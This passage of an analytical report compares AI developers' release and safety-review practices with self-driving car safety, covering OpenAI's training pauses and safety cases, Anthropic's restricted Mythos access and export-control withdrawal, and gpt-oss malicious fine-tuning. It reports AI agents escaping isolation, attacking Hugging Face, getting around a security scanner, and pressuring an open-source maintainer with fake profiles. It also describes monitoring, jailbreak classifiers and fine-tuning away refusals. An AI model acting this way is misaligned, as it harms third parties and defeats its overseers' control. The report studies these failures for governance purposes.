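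Johnson also saw how OpenAI could disagree. To reach the threshold, a model must be able to exploit unknown flaws "of all severity levels", and the ones used against Hugging Face may not have been severe enough. This room for dispute is a serious weakness in a stopping rule, because staff must decide how severe the flaws were and how well defended the target was at a time when a strict answer would halt their own work. The phantom-braking test requires no such judgment, since a single false alarm ends the run.

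A second dispute concerned the framework's lower threshold, High, which OpenAI had already applied to GPT-5.6. At that level, the framework calls for protections against a model deceiving its developers during heavy internal use. In February, critics had accused OpenAI of omitting these protections for an earlier model, GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI replied that the protections were required only for models that could also work independently for long periods, and that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown it could. Johnson pointed out that the models in the July incident were clearly able to work this way.

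The framework also gave OpenAI little guidance on what to do after a halt. According to Not For Private Gain, the framework set out no safeguards for Critical models because OpenAI had intended to add them before any model reached that level. OpenAI therefore had to decide which safeguards to require when it already had a model that needed them.

### Two pauses in training

Immediately after the incident, according to its August statement, OpenAI stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with access to the internet. It soon restored a more limited way to run code, then decided separately for each kind of work whether that work could resume.

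OpenAI said Astra had played no part in the Hugging Face attack. But when the company warned about Astra's cyber abilities on 7 August, it also paused internal activities that did not meet stricter security requirements, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

The August statement also disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release. In this training, a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for success, so it may learn to break rules to get the reward. OpenAI kept its largest planned run on hold for longer while it tested its safeguards on smaller ones. Not For Private Gain dates the restart of that run to 28 August, six days before Astra's release.

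Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* contrasts OpenAI's pause with the position of its main rival, Anthropic, which had just argued that its own safeguards made a pause unnecessary. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, welcomed the pause. She argued that developers should take as long as they need to meet a reasonable safety standard, rather than pause for a fixed period. Her approach is close to a readiness review, in which the release date depends on the evidence. But it only works if somebody has defined the standard, and OpenAI had not finished doing so.

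In its second pause, on 25 September, OpenAI stopped training, evaluation and tool use for its latest models but kept ChatGPT and the public API running. Five days earlier, an agent in training had got around its network restrictions and reached a public chatbot service, according to *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026) in the Beijing newspaper 北京商报. Monitoring software raised an alert within 15 minutes, and staff intervened three minutes later. OpenAI said it would abandon the affected run and start a new one with more training against such behaviour.

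OpenAI responded far more quickly than in July, when it needed a week and another company's announcement to respond. The new monitoring evidently helped, although the isolation failed again. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) quotes the company's promise to resume training "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" in place. OpenAI gave no date for resuming and expected to pause again.

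### Safety cases for training runs

Three days after announcing the second pause, OpenAI published guidelines for deciding whether to proceed with a training run. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, the documentation would amount to a safety case, which OpenAI's framework had not previously required for training.

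*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article by 卜 for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, describes the procedure. The training team has to explain how it will discourage bad behaviour, contain the model and monitor it. Someone from another team then looks for holes in the argument, independently assesses the risk and writes a dissent, to which the training team must respond. Waymo's safety-case template also has columns for limits and alternatives, but the people making the argument fill them in themselves, and they have more reason to be lenient than someone outside the project.

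Senior leaders review the safety case next. They include the head of research or a research vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and each can veto the run. This is stricter than OpenAI's procedure for releases, where the chief executive can overrule the advisory group. If three reviewers each had a 50% chance of missing a flaw and judged independently, all three would miss it one time in eight. The real chance is probably higher, because they read the same documents and work for the same company.

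Some of the rules apply once training has begun. Staff must acknowledge a high-priority alert within a set time, or the run pauses automatically. This rule addresses alerts that nobody looks at. It would still allow what happened on 27 June, when people looked at a warning and chose to continue. OpenAI also wants a plan for pausing every affected run at once if somebody discovers a flaw that undermines the safety case, such as a new security hole.

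The senior leader in charge of a run answers for its safety case and for the response to any incident, and OpenAI takes this into account in performance reviews. Oversight bodies such as the board's Safety and Security Committee can see the safety case, and auditors get enough access to check it. Committee members may struggle to use their access. Not For Private Gain notes that they serve part-time and found no public evidence that they have their own staff. The committee can affect decisions, since its chair has testified that it formally requested delays to two models. But Not For Private Gain could not establish whether anyone had told the committee about the earlier isolation failures.

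Neither the dissent nor the veto provides an acceptance criterion. Three executives who each know they can stop a run may still disagree about how likely an escape must be before they should. The guidelines make it harder for one enthusiastic team to approve its own work, but they leave most of the judgement to the reviewers.

### Rules in force and rules still to come

In November OpenAI gave a fuller account of its safeguards in *Managing frontier AI risk*, which divides them into three stages. During research, staff contain models in isolated environments. During internal deployment, they test the model's alignment and monitor its behaviour closely. During external deployment, they also guard against misuse by customers.

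The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 reports in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) that OpenAI trains models without an internet connection during the research stage. Work stops automatically if monitors detect that a model has reached the internet anyway, and staff can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of giving the order.

The time before that order may matter more. Under the August rules, OpenAI aimed to raise an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring system detecting something suspicious. If staff could not rule out a false alarm within another 30 minutes, they were expected to pause the work. If the 17,000 actions against Hugging Face were spread evenly over 48 hours, the agents took about 350 an hour. At that rate, they would have taken three or four in 35 seconds, but hundreds while people were deciding whether to pause. An automatic stop avoids that delay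 if the monitors detect the problem.

These measures have reached different stages, according to OpenAI's own descriptions and press reports of them.

| Measure | Status |
|---|---|
| Stronger isolation for work that runs model-written code | Required since August, when some work was still on hold until it complied |
| Monitoring of tool-using training and tests for models as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol | Required since August |
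| Offline training, automatic stops and the 35-second halt | In place by November |
| Written dissent, individual vetoes, pauses for unanswered alerts, committee access | OpenAI was putting these into practice in September |
| A framework that codifies the rules for training | OpenAI was still writing it in September |
| Safety cases as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power | An aspiration, which OpenAI calls its "north star" |

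The monitoring uses a lot of computing power, roughly 20% of the amount used to run the monitored models. OpenAI's willingness to commit that much suggests it takes the problem seriously, but the public has only the company's word that the rules are working.

A veto held by insiders is easier to trust if outside auditors can see when it is used. On 12 September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to give independent evaluators lasting access similar to an employee's. The following month, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Korbak, Wang and Balesni. They included a co-leader of its safety-case programme and its technical contact for METR, an outside evaluator that took part in the Hugging Face investigation. Their letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, urges the company not to use their dismissal as a reason to abandon the promise. They maintain that they acted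 within its policies, but the letter gives only one side of the dispute. The reason for wanting outside auditors applies whoever is right about the dismissals.

### A test car in Tempe

Harm before release has also happened in the car industry. On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car running Uber's driving software struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber had not approved the software for driverless service, and an operator sat behind the wheel to take over if it failed.

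The National Transportation Safety Board published its investigation in 2019. The car had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software never classified her as a pedestrian, and its designers had not accounted for people crossing outside a crosswalk. The operator was looking at her phone. Uber had disabled the Volvo's emergency braking while Uber's own software was driving, and had cut the crew from two operators to one some months earlier.

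The board gave the operator's inattention as the probable cause. It also blamed Uber for inadequate risk assessment and poor supervision of its operators, and Arizona for insufficient oversight of testing. It recommended that Arizona require companies to apply for permission to test and submit a plan for managing the risk of crashes and inattentive operators. Someone outside the company would then review the application and decide whether testing could begin.

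Both companies used an unfinished system because they had a safeguard around it, but neither checked the safeguard well enough. Uber relied on a person who had little to do for hours at a time. OpenAI relied on isolation that its models had already breached, with its reasoning monitors switched off for that test. Uber knew its car would meet pedestrians and should have planned for them, whereas OpenAI's test was supposed to have no contact with anyone outside.

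### A review before each stage

A review before each stage of testing would have checked whether those safeguards were adequate. *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem* (Long, 2026) explains that safety engineers begin this work at the start of development and first decide what belongs to the system. If they draw the boundary too narrowly, nobody deals with the risks outside it. In Tempe the system included the operator, and at OpenAI it included the test environment and the staff who received the alerts. Long doubts that safety engineering can cope with very capable AI, but reviewers can assess the test environment without a theory of how the model thinks.

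For a cyber evaluation, the reviewers could require that no agent reach anything outside its environment, and that the test end after a single breach. They could approve a few agents at first, with the monitors running, and allow more only after checking the records. They could also name the person who must approve a restart. On 7 July, this last rule would have required someone to explain why the environment was safe again.

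Counting successful tests would give little reassurance. By the rule of three, 1,200 agents all staying inside would put the upper bound on the escape rate at about 1 in 400, but only if each agent were an independent trial. About 1,200 of OpenAI's agents were exchanging messages, so once one found a way out, others could learn of it. The whole evaluation is therefore closer to a single trial, much as one power cut tests a whole robotaxi fleet at once.

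The earliest reviews would also have the least evidence, because reviewers would have to decide whether a test is safe before engineers run it to find out what the model can do. They would have to assume that the model is more capable than its predecessor and ask whether the isolation would still hold. This will sometimes delay a harmless experiment. The review also won't help if the reviewers make the same judgement as the staff who saw the warning on 27 June, so they need to agree on the stopping conditions beforehand.

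### Internal use as a deployment

A model can finish its tests and never be released. *Scoop: Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe to release* (Mills, 2026) draws on conversations with more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside the two companies. They said the companies had unreleased models far more powerful than the public ones and were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. One option was to let customers benefit through science or business products, without direct access to the model.

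Keeping a model in-house prevents strangers from misusing it, but the danger that caused the July incident remains, and employees may connect the model to the company's own code and research systems. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe."

OpenAI paused internal use of a model built to work for long periods after incidents in which it acted in ways nobody would have approved. In one case, the model openly took steps to get around a security scanner. Each step could look acceptable on its own, even though the sequence as a whole was not. OpenAI rebuilt its safeguards so that monitors judged whole sequences of actions, and turned past incidents into tests it could run before deploying a model.

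In a readiness review for internal use, the reviewers would decide which employees may use the model, which systems it can reach and how many tasks it may run before the next review. They would have some advantages over those deciding on a public release, because they know who the users are and can test the model on the users' actual work, as OpenAI did with its 54,218 coding tasks. But the company also gains from using a stronger model in its own research, and outsiders are unlikely to notice if it approves one too readily.

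OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to comply with Californian and European law, leaves much of this to the company. The framework covers externally deployed models, but it covers internal use only "in some cases", where a model might get around human oversight. If OpenAI kept its most capable model in-house, it might never hold a release review for it. The decision to give employees access would then be the last point at which anyone had to judge whether the remaining risk was acceptable.

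## Anthropic's most advanced models: restricted access and withdrawal

A developer that thinks a model is too dangerous for the public can still offer it to a short list of outside users. Anthropic did this in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model unusually good at breaking into software. Such a list, like OpenAI's access levels for GPT-6 Astra, is a general-purpose model's closest equivalent to an operational design domain.

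Anthropic had described this kind of vetting in 2024, when it planned to judge each partner on its overall trustworthiness and the benefit of its proposed use. It can investigate a partner before granting access, but how the partner uses the model is harder to check because that can change with every request.

### The first users of Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced the arrangement on 7 April in *Project Glasswing* (2026). It named eleven outside partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. They were to use the model to find and fix weaknesses in their own systems and in open-source code. Anthropic expected them to scan code, test finished programs without seeing the source, and carry out penetration tests, which are authorised attacks meant to find a system's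 weaknesses.

Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview because the model had found thousands of serious flaws in a few weeks of testing, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. In Linux, the model combined several flaws on its own to turn ordinary user access into complete control of a machine. Anthropic expected others to have such abilities soon and wanted to give defenders a head start.

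Anthropic had no plans for a general release of Mythos Preview. It hoped to release models of this class widely one day, but first it needed safeguards that could detect and block their most dangerous outputs. It planned to try new safeguards on a less dangerous model first, which is sensible because a failure there would do less harm.

Exposure can be high even with few users. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits, which would buy 800 billion output tokens at the price it set for later use, $125 per million. Waymo caps its cars' mileage, but Anthropic was encouraging its partners to use the model heavily.

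Anthropic reported in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2 June 2026) that partners had found more than 10,000 high-severity or critical flaws. It also added about 150 organisations, bringing the total to roughly 200 partners in more than 15 countries, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 is out for public use*.

### One model with two sets of safeguards

A week later, on 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to approved partners. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) notes that less than three months earlier, the company had considered no existing safeguards sufficient for such a model. Anthropic's system card (2026) describes Fable and Mythos as two configurations of one model. Fable has strong safeguards on dangerous subjects, and Mythos has some of those safeguards lifted, so a review of the model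 alone could not have distinguished the two releases.

If Fable's safeguards flag a request, a less capable model answers it instead. Hawley reports in *Anthropic Launches Claude Fable 5, Its Most Powerful Public AI Model Yet* that the safeguards flag some requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and some that look like distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. The biology safeguards were too cautious at first, like a self-driving car that stops whenever it is uncertain, and Anthropic later changed them to flag fewer harmless requests.

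Anthropic also required customers to let it keep their prompts and the model's answers for 30 days to monitor for misuse. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* explains that this overrode existing agreements to store nothing, and that customers could not opt out. By November, according to the product page *Claude Fable 5.2*, Anthropic was letting eligible customers avoid storage until it finished a monitoring system that works on data kept in the customers' own infrastructure. Until then, Anthropic can presumably still block a request from those customers as it arrives, but it cannot search a month of their past requests for patterns.

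Anthropic kept the division between the two models through two upgrades. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that on 1 September Anthropic released Fable 5.1 to the public and Mythos 5.1 to vetted partners in fields such as cybersecurity and the life sciences. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), published on 9 November, Anthropic invited organisations in those two fields to apply for access to Mythos through its verification programmes. The cybersecurity programme has had three tiers of access since October, and the original Glasswing partners moved into one of them.

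Those tiers also cover advanced cyber abilities in Claude Opus 5.5, the model Anthropic recommends for most everyday work. Anthropic reported that, with safeguards off, Opus 5.5 scored 81.3% on a test of rediscovering known software flaws, compared with 78.3% for Mythos 5.1, which the company had restricted only weeks before. These results suggest why the tiers include Opus 5.5, since restricting only Mythos models would soon have failed to contain this cyber ability.

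### Who decides, and by what standard

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets out the company's rules for catastrophic risk. Under version 3.4, in force since July, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee who oversees the policy, make the final decision on the risk assessment and any release plans that depend on it. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body outside management that helps choose the directors. At Waymo, a board of executives makes the equivalent decision.

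The main document they approve is a Risk Report, which Anthropic publishes every three to six months regardless of when it releases models. The report covers all of the company's public models and some internal ones. If Anthropic releases a significantly more capable model between reports, it has to publish a separate analysis, which comes closer to a readiness review.

The policy describes residual risk as "the leftover risk after accounting for our mitigations", which is almost the same as the car industry's description. But Anthropic does not state in advance how much leftover risk it would accept. In earlier versions of the policy, Anthropic committed to reducing the risk from its models to acceptable levels, whatever other developers did. It dropped that commitment in February 2026 and now explains in each Risk Report whether it believes the benefits justify the risks.

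Anthropic defends the change by arguing that if a careful developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the world might be less safe. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* points out that Anthropic can now call the industry's total risk unacceptably high and still decide to proceed. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz objects that the rewrite broke promises people had relied on when making important decisions.

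Waymo's human benchmark is also a comparison of this kind, but a robotaxi trip usually replaces a trip by a human driver. A new frontier model may draw some customers away from less careful companies, but it can also introduce an ability that no earlier model had. As a check, the policy requires both the board and the Trust to approve the Risk Report if a comparison with competitors plays a major role in the decision.

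In October 2024, Anthropic also stopped specifying in advance the tests it uses to determine whether a model has reached a capability threshold. Prespecified tests could miss new dangers or be too strict, and its best tests changed too often for the board to approve them beforehand. These difficulties are real, and OpenAI's preliminary pass marks for biology suggest that it has them too. However, Anthropic's staff may now choose the tests after they already have a fair idea of what the model can do.

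The policy's table of thresholds covers chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and automated research. It does not cover cyberattacks, the danger for which Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview. In that model's system card, Anthropic attributes the restriction to a large increase in capabilities. The company seems to have made its most cautious release decision because of a danger for which its policy sets no threshold. This reflects well on Anthropic's judgement, but outsiders have no rule for predicting similar decisions in future.

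### From "very low" to "low"

In August 2026 Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned AI in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Axios also describes an internal model that appeared to be more powerful than Mythos and that Anthropic did not plan to release. Anthropic said its arguments "likely still support" the old rating but that it changed the rating because it was less certain, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

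Anthropic first described the alignment risk of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 as "low" in the summary of their system card, then corrected this to "very low" on 25 June, 16 days after the launch. When it released Fable 5.1 in September, it rated the risk "low rather than very low". Anthropic has released models at both ratings and has not published a rating at which it would refuse to release one, so it is hard to tell what either rating means for a release.

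In March, METR (2026) examined some of the arguments behind these ratings when it reviewed a report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage its developer's work. METR found the evidence mostly clear but doubted some of the reasoning. It also warned that the alignment tests would be weaker evidence if the model could tell it was being tested.

METR's next review was more critical. In its February Risk Report, Anthropic had argued that the catastrophic risk from its models automating research was very low, based partly on a survey of how staff used the model. METR (2026) concluded in May that the report did not adequately support this claim. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR objected to the survey's sample size and framing, and noted that people are poor at answering such questions accurately. The risk may still have been very low. For Fable 5.1, METR's testing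 was consistent with Anthropic's own assessment of automated research.

These reviews came too late to serve as a gate. METR published the second review about three months after the report, and the review did not cover Mythos Preview, which partners were already using by then. The policy requires outside review only if a report covers a model that has crossed the automated-research threshold and Anthropic has removed important information from the public version. The Trust can also request a review, but according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*, it did not request one for the August report.

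Anthropic asked Mythos 5 to review the August draft and gave it access to internal messages, documents and code. The Next Web reports that the review took 24 minutes. The model may have caught omissions that a person would have needed weeks to find, but it could not replace an independent reviewer, because the report was about the risks of Anthropic's own models.

### Eighteen days under export controls

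On 12 June, three days after Fable 5 went on sale, the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic an "is-informed" letter, which tells a particular company that it needs a licence for a particular export. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Anthropic now needed a licence to export or transfer its Mythos and Fable models, or to give any foreign person access to them, including its own foreign employees. The law firm calls the extension of export controls to AI models, and to access to them, unprecedented.

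Anthropic disabled both models for all users, presumably because it had no quick way to separate them by nationality. The government did not publish its order. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* relies on Anthropic's account, in which the order cited "national security authorities" and officials were worried about reported jailbreaks of the models.

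That concern explains the action against Fable better than the action against Mythos. A jailbreak could give a Fable user abilities that Anthropic had blocked, but the company had already allowed Mythos partners some of those abilities. The order also took Mythos away from organisations using it to repair software. By the end of June, the department had allowed access for specific trusted partners, which partly restored Anthropic's original arrangement.

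The department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that a new classifier blocked the jailbreak technique in over 99% of cases. This figure does not cover other techniques. If 1% of attempts still got through, a user who tried a hundred variations could expect about one success, though repeated attempts might also attract attention.

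It is also unclear whether the classifier persuaded the government. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that his department had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests, according to Bove (2026) in Fortune. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reported that it was unclear which changes or assurances had led officials to withdraw the controls. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, later told Congress that other agencies had not conducted a review and that the law did not require one, S&P Global (2026) reported.

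### A voluntary framework for early access

The Commerce Department acted ten days after an executive order that had set out a less restrictive approach. According to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026), the order called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release, and it expressly disclaimed any licensing requirement. Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls* dates the order to 2 June.

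Early access could fill a gap in the company reviews, because outside experts would see a model while its developer could still delay the launch. But companies are less free to refuse a voluntary arrangement if the government has just forced one of them to withdraw its best models. DW reports that officials also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. Lawfare concludes that the result is a licensing system in practice.

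If the government's tests amount to licensing, developers and the public know little about how to obtain a licence. In early November the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026). Without published acceptance criteria, a developer cannot prepare for the tests, and the public cannot tell whether officials treat competing companies alike. Some test details should stay secret because they could help attackers, but that is a weaker reason to conceal who makes the decision and what can happen to a model that does badly.

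### Comparison with a vehicle recall

Just Security also published an article by Justin Hendrix with "The Mythos Recall" in its title. The comparison to a vehicle recall is natural because in both cases someone finds a fault in a product already in use and the company has to act, but the procedures are very different, as Waymo's first school bus recall shows.

| | Waymo's school bus recall, 2025 | Anthropic's withdrawal, 2026 |
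|---|---|---|
| Who decided | Waymo's Safety Board, during a federal investigation | The US Commerce Department |
| Stated fault | A software change that led cars to pass stopped school buses | Reported ways around the safeguards |
| Official record | Public filing with the cause, the remedy and the number of cars | Unpublished order |
| Service during the repair | Cars kept driving | Both models unavailable, with later exceptions for trusted partners |
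| What counted as a remedy | New software on every affected car | No published condition |

The Commerce Department acted much faster than Waymo, which took eight weeks to complete its fix. If a jailbreak could have helped someone attack a hospital or power grid, eight weeks would have been far too long. An emergency order can be justified before anyone has established the full cause.

For that reason, the withdrawal is more like California's suspension of Cruise's permits than a recall. But the California regulator had issued those permits and already supervised Cruise's driverless service, whereas the Commerce Department used a law about foreign access to address a reported weakness in safeguards that an American user could exploit just as well. A recall also leaves a record for later use. NHTSA could ask whether Waymo's remedy had worked because Waymo had stated what the remedy was. Nobody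 outside the government and Anthropic can make the same check for Fable 5.

### What a list of approved users controls

Anthropic knows which organisations are using a restricted model and can admit or cut off each one separately, as OpenAI can with its vetted defenders. There is weak evidence that the restriction helps. In its September threat report, Anthropic (2026) described cases of misuse from December 2025 to August 2026. The people involved had used its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. But far fewer people had access to Mythos, and the report could include only misuse that Anthropic had detected.

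Approving a user does not control what that user will ask for. A bank may use Mythos to test its own network, and a dishonest employee could send nearly the same instructions to attack a competitor's. Anthropic can see the requests but may not know who owns the target network.

A longer list of partners also gives attackers more chances to steal access. Suppose each partner has a 1% chance per year (an invented figure) of having its login details stolen, independently of the others. With 50 partners, the chance of at least one theft in a year is 1 − 0.99^50, or about 39%. With 200 partners, it is about 87%. The chance rises with the number of partners even if Anthropic vets the last one as carefully as the first.

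Monitoring can also fail within a trusted group. The 133 million chats reported by The Next Web were from contractors, whose conversations Anthropic's biology filters did not cover for eleven months. A company may be less likely to notice such a gap where it expects no trouble.

Vetting the user also does not control what the model does on its own. The UK institute AISI is about as trustworthy a user as Anthropic could choose, yet in August it disclosed that Mythos 5 agents had targeted real people and organisations during one of its cybersecurity tests. According to a letter from the office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, one agent tried to put malicious code into an open-source project and used fake profiles to pressure the person overseeing it. A follow-up letter from the same office concerns incidents in Anthropic's own tests. The earliest incident went undetected for about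 three months. Anthropic began reviewing its records two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack.

Limiting Mythos to a short list of partners also makes it harder for competitors to copy the model through distillation, because they would first need a partner's access. But Fable is the same underlying model, and anyone can pay to use it. The restriction therefore does little to protect abilities outside the blocked subjects, such as general programming, although Anthropic tries to detect distillation there too.

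If someone stole the model's weights, the list would be irrelevant, and Anthropic could not withdraw the stolen copy as it withdrew Fable in June. For the most dangerous models, Anthropic recommends that the whole industry adopt security strong enough to resist well-resourced attackers, but it does not commit to meeting that standard unilaterally. In May 2025 it also excluded sophisticated insiders from the threats its security standard covered at the time, reasoning that few employees could carry out such a theft.

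## Open-weight release: OpenAI's gpt-oss

A developer can also give up control of a model deliberately, as OpenAI did on 5 August 2025 when it published the weights of gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) acknowledges that determined attackers could retrain the models to cause harm, and that OpenAI could not then add safeguards or revoke access. A review of such a release has to consider both the published model and what other people could turn it into.

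### Retraining the model as an attacker would

OpenAI trained gpt-oss to refuse dangerous requests, but anyone with the weights can train the refusals away. Before the release, its staff therefore tried to make the larger model as dangerous as they could. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, call this malicious fine-tuning. They assumed an attacker with technical skill, good training software and a seven-figure dollar budget for computing, who could retrain gpt-oss extensively but not build a similar model from scratch.

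OpenAI's staff began by rewarding gpt-oss for complying with unsafe requests, until it refused almost none. For biology, they then trained it to search the web and gave it specialist data. Early experiments showed it was furthest behind human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, so they had another OpenAI model, o3, insert errors into published protocols and trained gpt-oss to spot them. For cybersecurity, they trained it on 264 practice hacking challenges. They did not try to increase its ability to speed up AI research, which they considered far below the High threshold.

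The review had two acceptance criteria. The retrained model had to stay below OpenAI's High threshold, which a model reaches in biology if it can give novices meaningful help to create known biological threats. The release also had to avoid significantly advancing the biological abilities of open-weight models. Only the second criterion depended on what other companies had published.

### Below o3, and close to other open models

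In biology, the retrained model beat o3 by one point on a test of practical laboratory knowledge and scored lower on the other three main tests. OpenAI had rated o3 below High, so it took these results as evidence that gpt-oss was below High too. On ProtocolQA, a test of finding errors in published protocols, every model scored below the median expert's 42%.

The extra cybersecurity training made little difference. The retrained model scored three points below o3 on professional-level challenges and failed every simulated network attack it attempted without hints. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional set. An attacker could make that many attempts on a private copy of some software, but doing so on a live system would probably attract attention.

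Many of the model's failures came from poor time management, trouble using tools and abandoning promising approaches, and had little to do with hacking knowledge. This makes the result less reassuring for a permanent release, because better software for running the model may later remove some of those weaknesses.

OpenAI first compared gpt-oss with another open model, DeepSeek R1-0528, and added Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2 when other companies released them during the review. The retrained gpt-oss was generally the strongest of the four in biology, though often by a small margin. Without retraining or web browsing, it had a close open-weight rival on most tests. OpenAI had not retrained the rival models, so the comparison probably exaggerated how much gpt-oss added. Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might add a small amount of biological capability without substantially advancing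 the frontier.

The Safety Advisory Group agreed that gpt-oss had not reached High, but o3 was already close to that threshold. METR (2025) points out that o3 had exceeded the expert baselines on all of OpenAI's four biology evaluations except ProtocolQA. A model slightly weaker than o3 could therefore also be close to High, and the finding depended heavily on ProtocolQA. One outside recommendation was to remove ProtocolQA from the criteria because it covers real laboratory problems imperfectly. OpenAI kept it because removing it would have left a major gap.

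### What the outside reviewers could examine

OpenAI asked METR, the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang to review its methods. It said that retraining the model took so many resources that it preferred to have outsiders check its work rather than repeat it. The reviewers made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 marked as urgent. For example, it added a protocol test whose answers were not available online.

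As a reviewer, METR could make only recommendations that OpenAI could carry out within 14 business days, and OpenAI did not ask it whether releasing the weights was a good idea. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement that gave OpenAI approval over its published account. METR says that this arrangement did not change its conclusions, but that it removed a reference to an earlier draft at OpenAI's request.

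METR's main objection was that OpenAI had not published clear criteria for rating a model High. OpenAI's model card lists METR's recommendation on this point as implemented, but METR considers it only partly addressed. When METR raised it again, OpenAI replied that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology, but did not disclose the thresholds, its reasons for them or how it had registered them. OpenAI may well have set its thresholds before the evaluation, as a readiness review requires, but METR had no way to check. METR suggests that a developer could at least show outside reviewers the current thresholds before each evaluation.

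Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* criticizes the decision for relying on internal frameworks without outside oversight. It also notes that DeepSeek and Alibaba released open models of similar ability within weeks, without presenting comparable evaluations. OpenAI's review was unusually thorough for the field. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez et al., 2026) examined 37 open-weight model families released from January 2025 to April 2026. Only one met all four of the paper's proposed standards, and most met none.

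### The approval conditions that disappear

Waymo can restrict a release to certain roads and weather, but OpenAI could only attach a licence and a usage policy to gpt-oss. These may influence companies concerned about legal risk, but they will not stop a criminal. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework lists three kinds of safeguard against malicious users: refusals that resist attack, monitoring of use, and restricting access to trusted people. Users can remove the refusals from an open-weight model, and the developer can no longer monitor use or restrict access once it publishes the weights.

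The developer also loses control of the pace of the rollout when it publishes the weights, because everyone gets access at the same time. It could first offer the model as a hosted service for a few months, which would reveal some problems while it could still respond.

OpenAI cannot cap exposure either. People can run the smaller gpt-oss model on a machine with 16 gigabytes of memory and the larger one on a single 80-gigabyte processor, so OpenAI cannot count or limit the tasks they run. Users can also increase the rate of harm by retraining the model.

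Monitoring an open-weight model is left to whoever runs it. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) notes that developers cannot monitor or moderate how people use open models. OpenAI tried to make monitoring easier for others by not training gpt-oss to keep bad thoughts out of its written reasoning. A model trained that way may learn to hide its intentions. A company using gpt-oss can therefore check its reasoning for warning signs, but an attacker has no reason to do so.

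OpenAI cannot recall gpt-oss. It restored the previous version of GPT-4o in about a day, but if it found a similar fault in gpt-oss, it could only publish a corrected model and ask people to switch. Anyone misusing the old model could keep it. Honest users also benefit from being able to keep a model. Anthropic's customers lost Fable 5 for 18 days because of a government order, whereas a hospital running gpt-oss on its own computers would have kept its model.

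The safeguards most likely to survive an open-weight release are gaps in what the model has learned. OpenAI filtered hazardous biology out of the training data and roughly halved several biology datasets. But gpt-oss did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, a model of similar general ability that OpenAI had trained without that reduction. Wallace and colleagues think future open releases will probably need new methods, such as ways to stop users from retraining a model for certain tasks.

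Waymo counts its ability to react after a release as part of its readiness. A developer of open-weight models cannot rely on this in the same way, so its targets should be stricter than those for a hosted model with the same abilities. Stricter targets also make sense because OpenAI, in its Preparedness Framework, treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do and promises to reassess as techniques improve. If OpenAI later found that gpt-oss had reached the framework's High threshold, it could warn people but could not withdraw the model.

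### Marginal risk as an acceptance criterion

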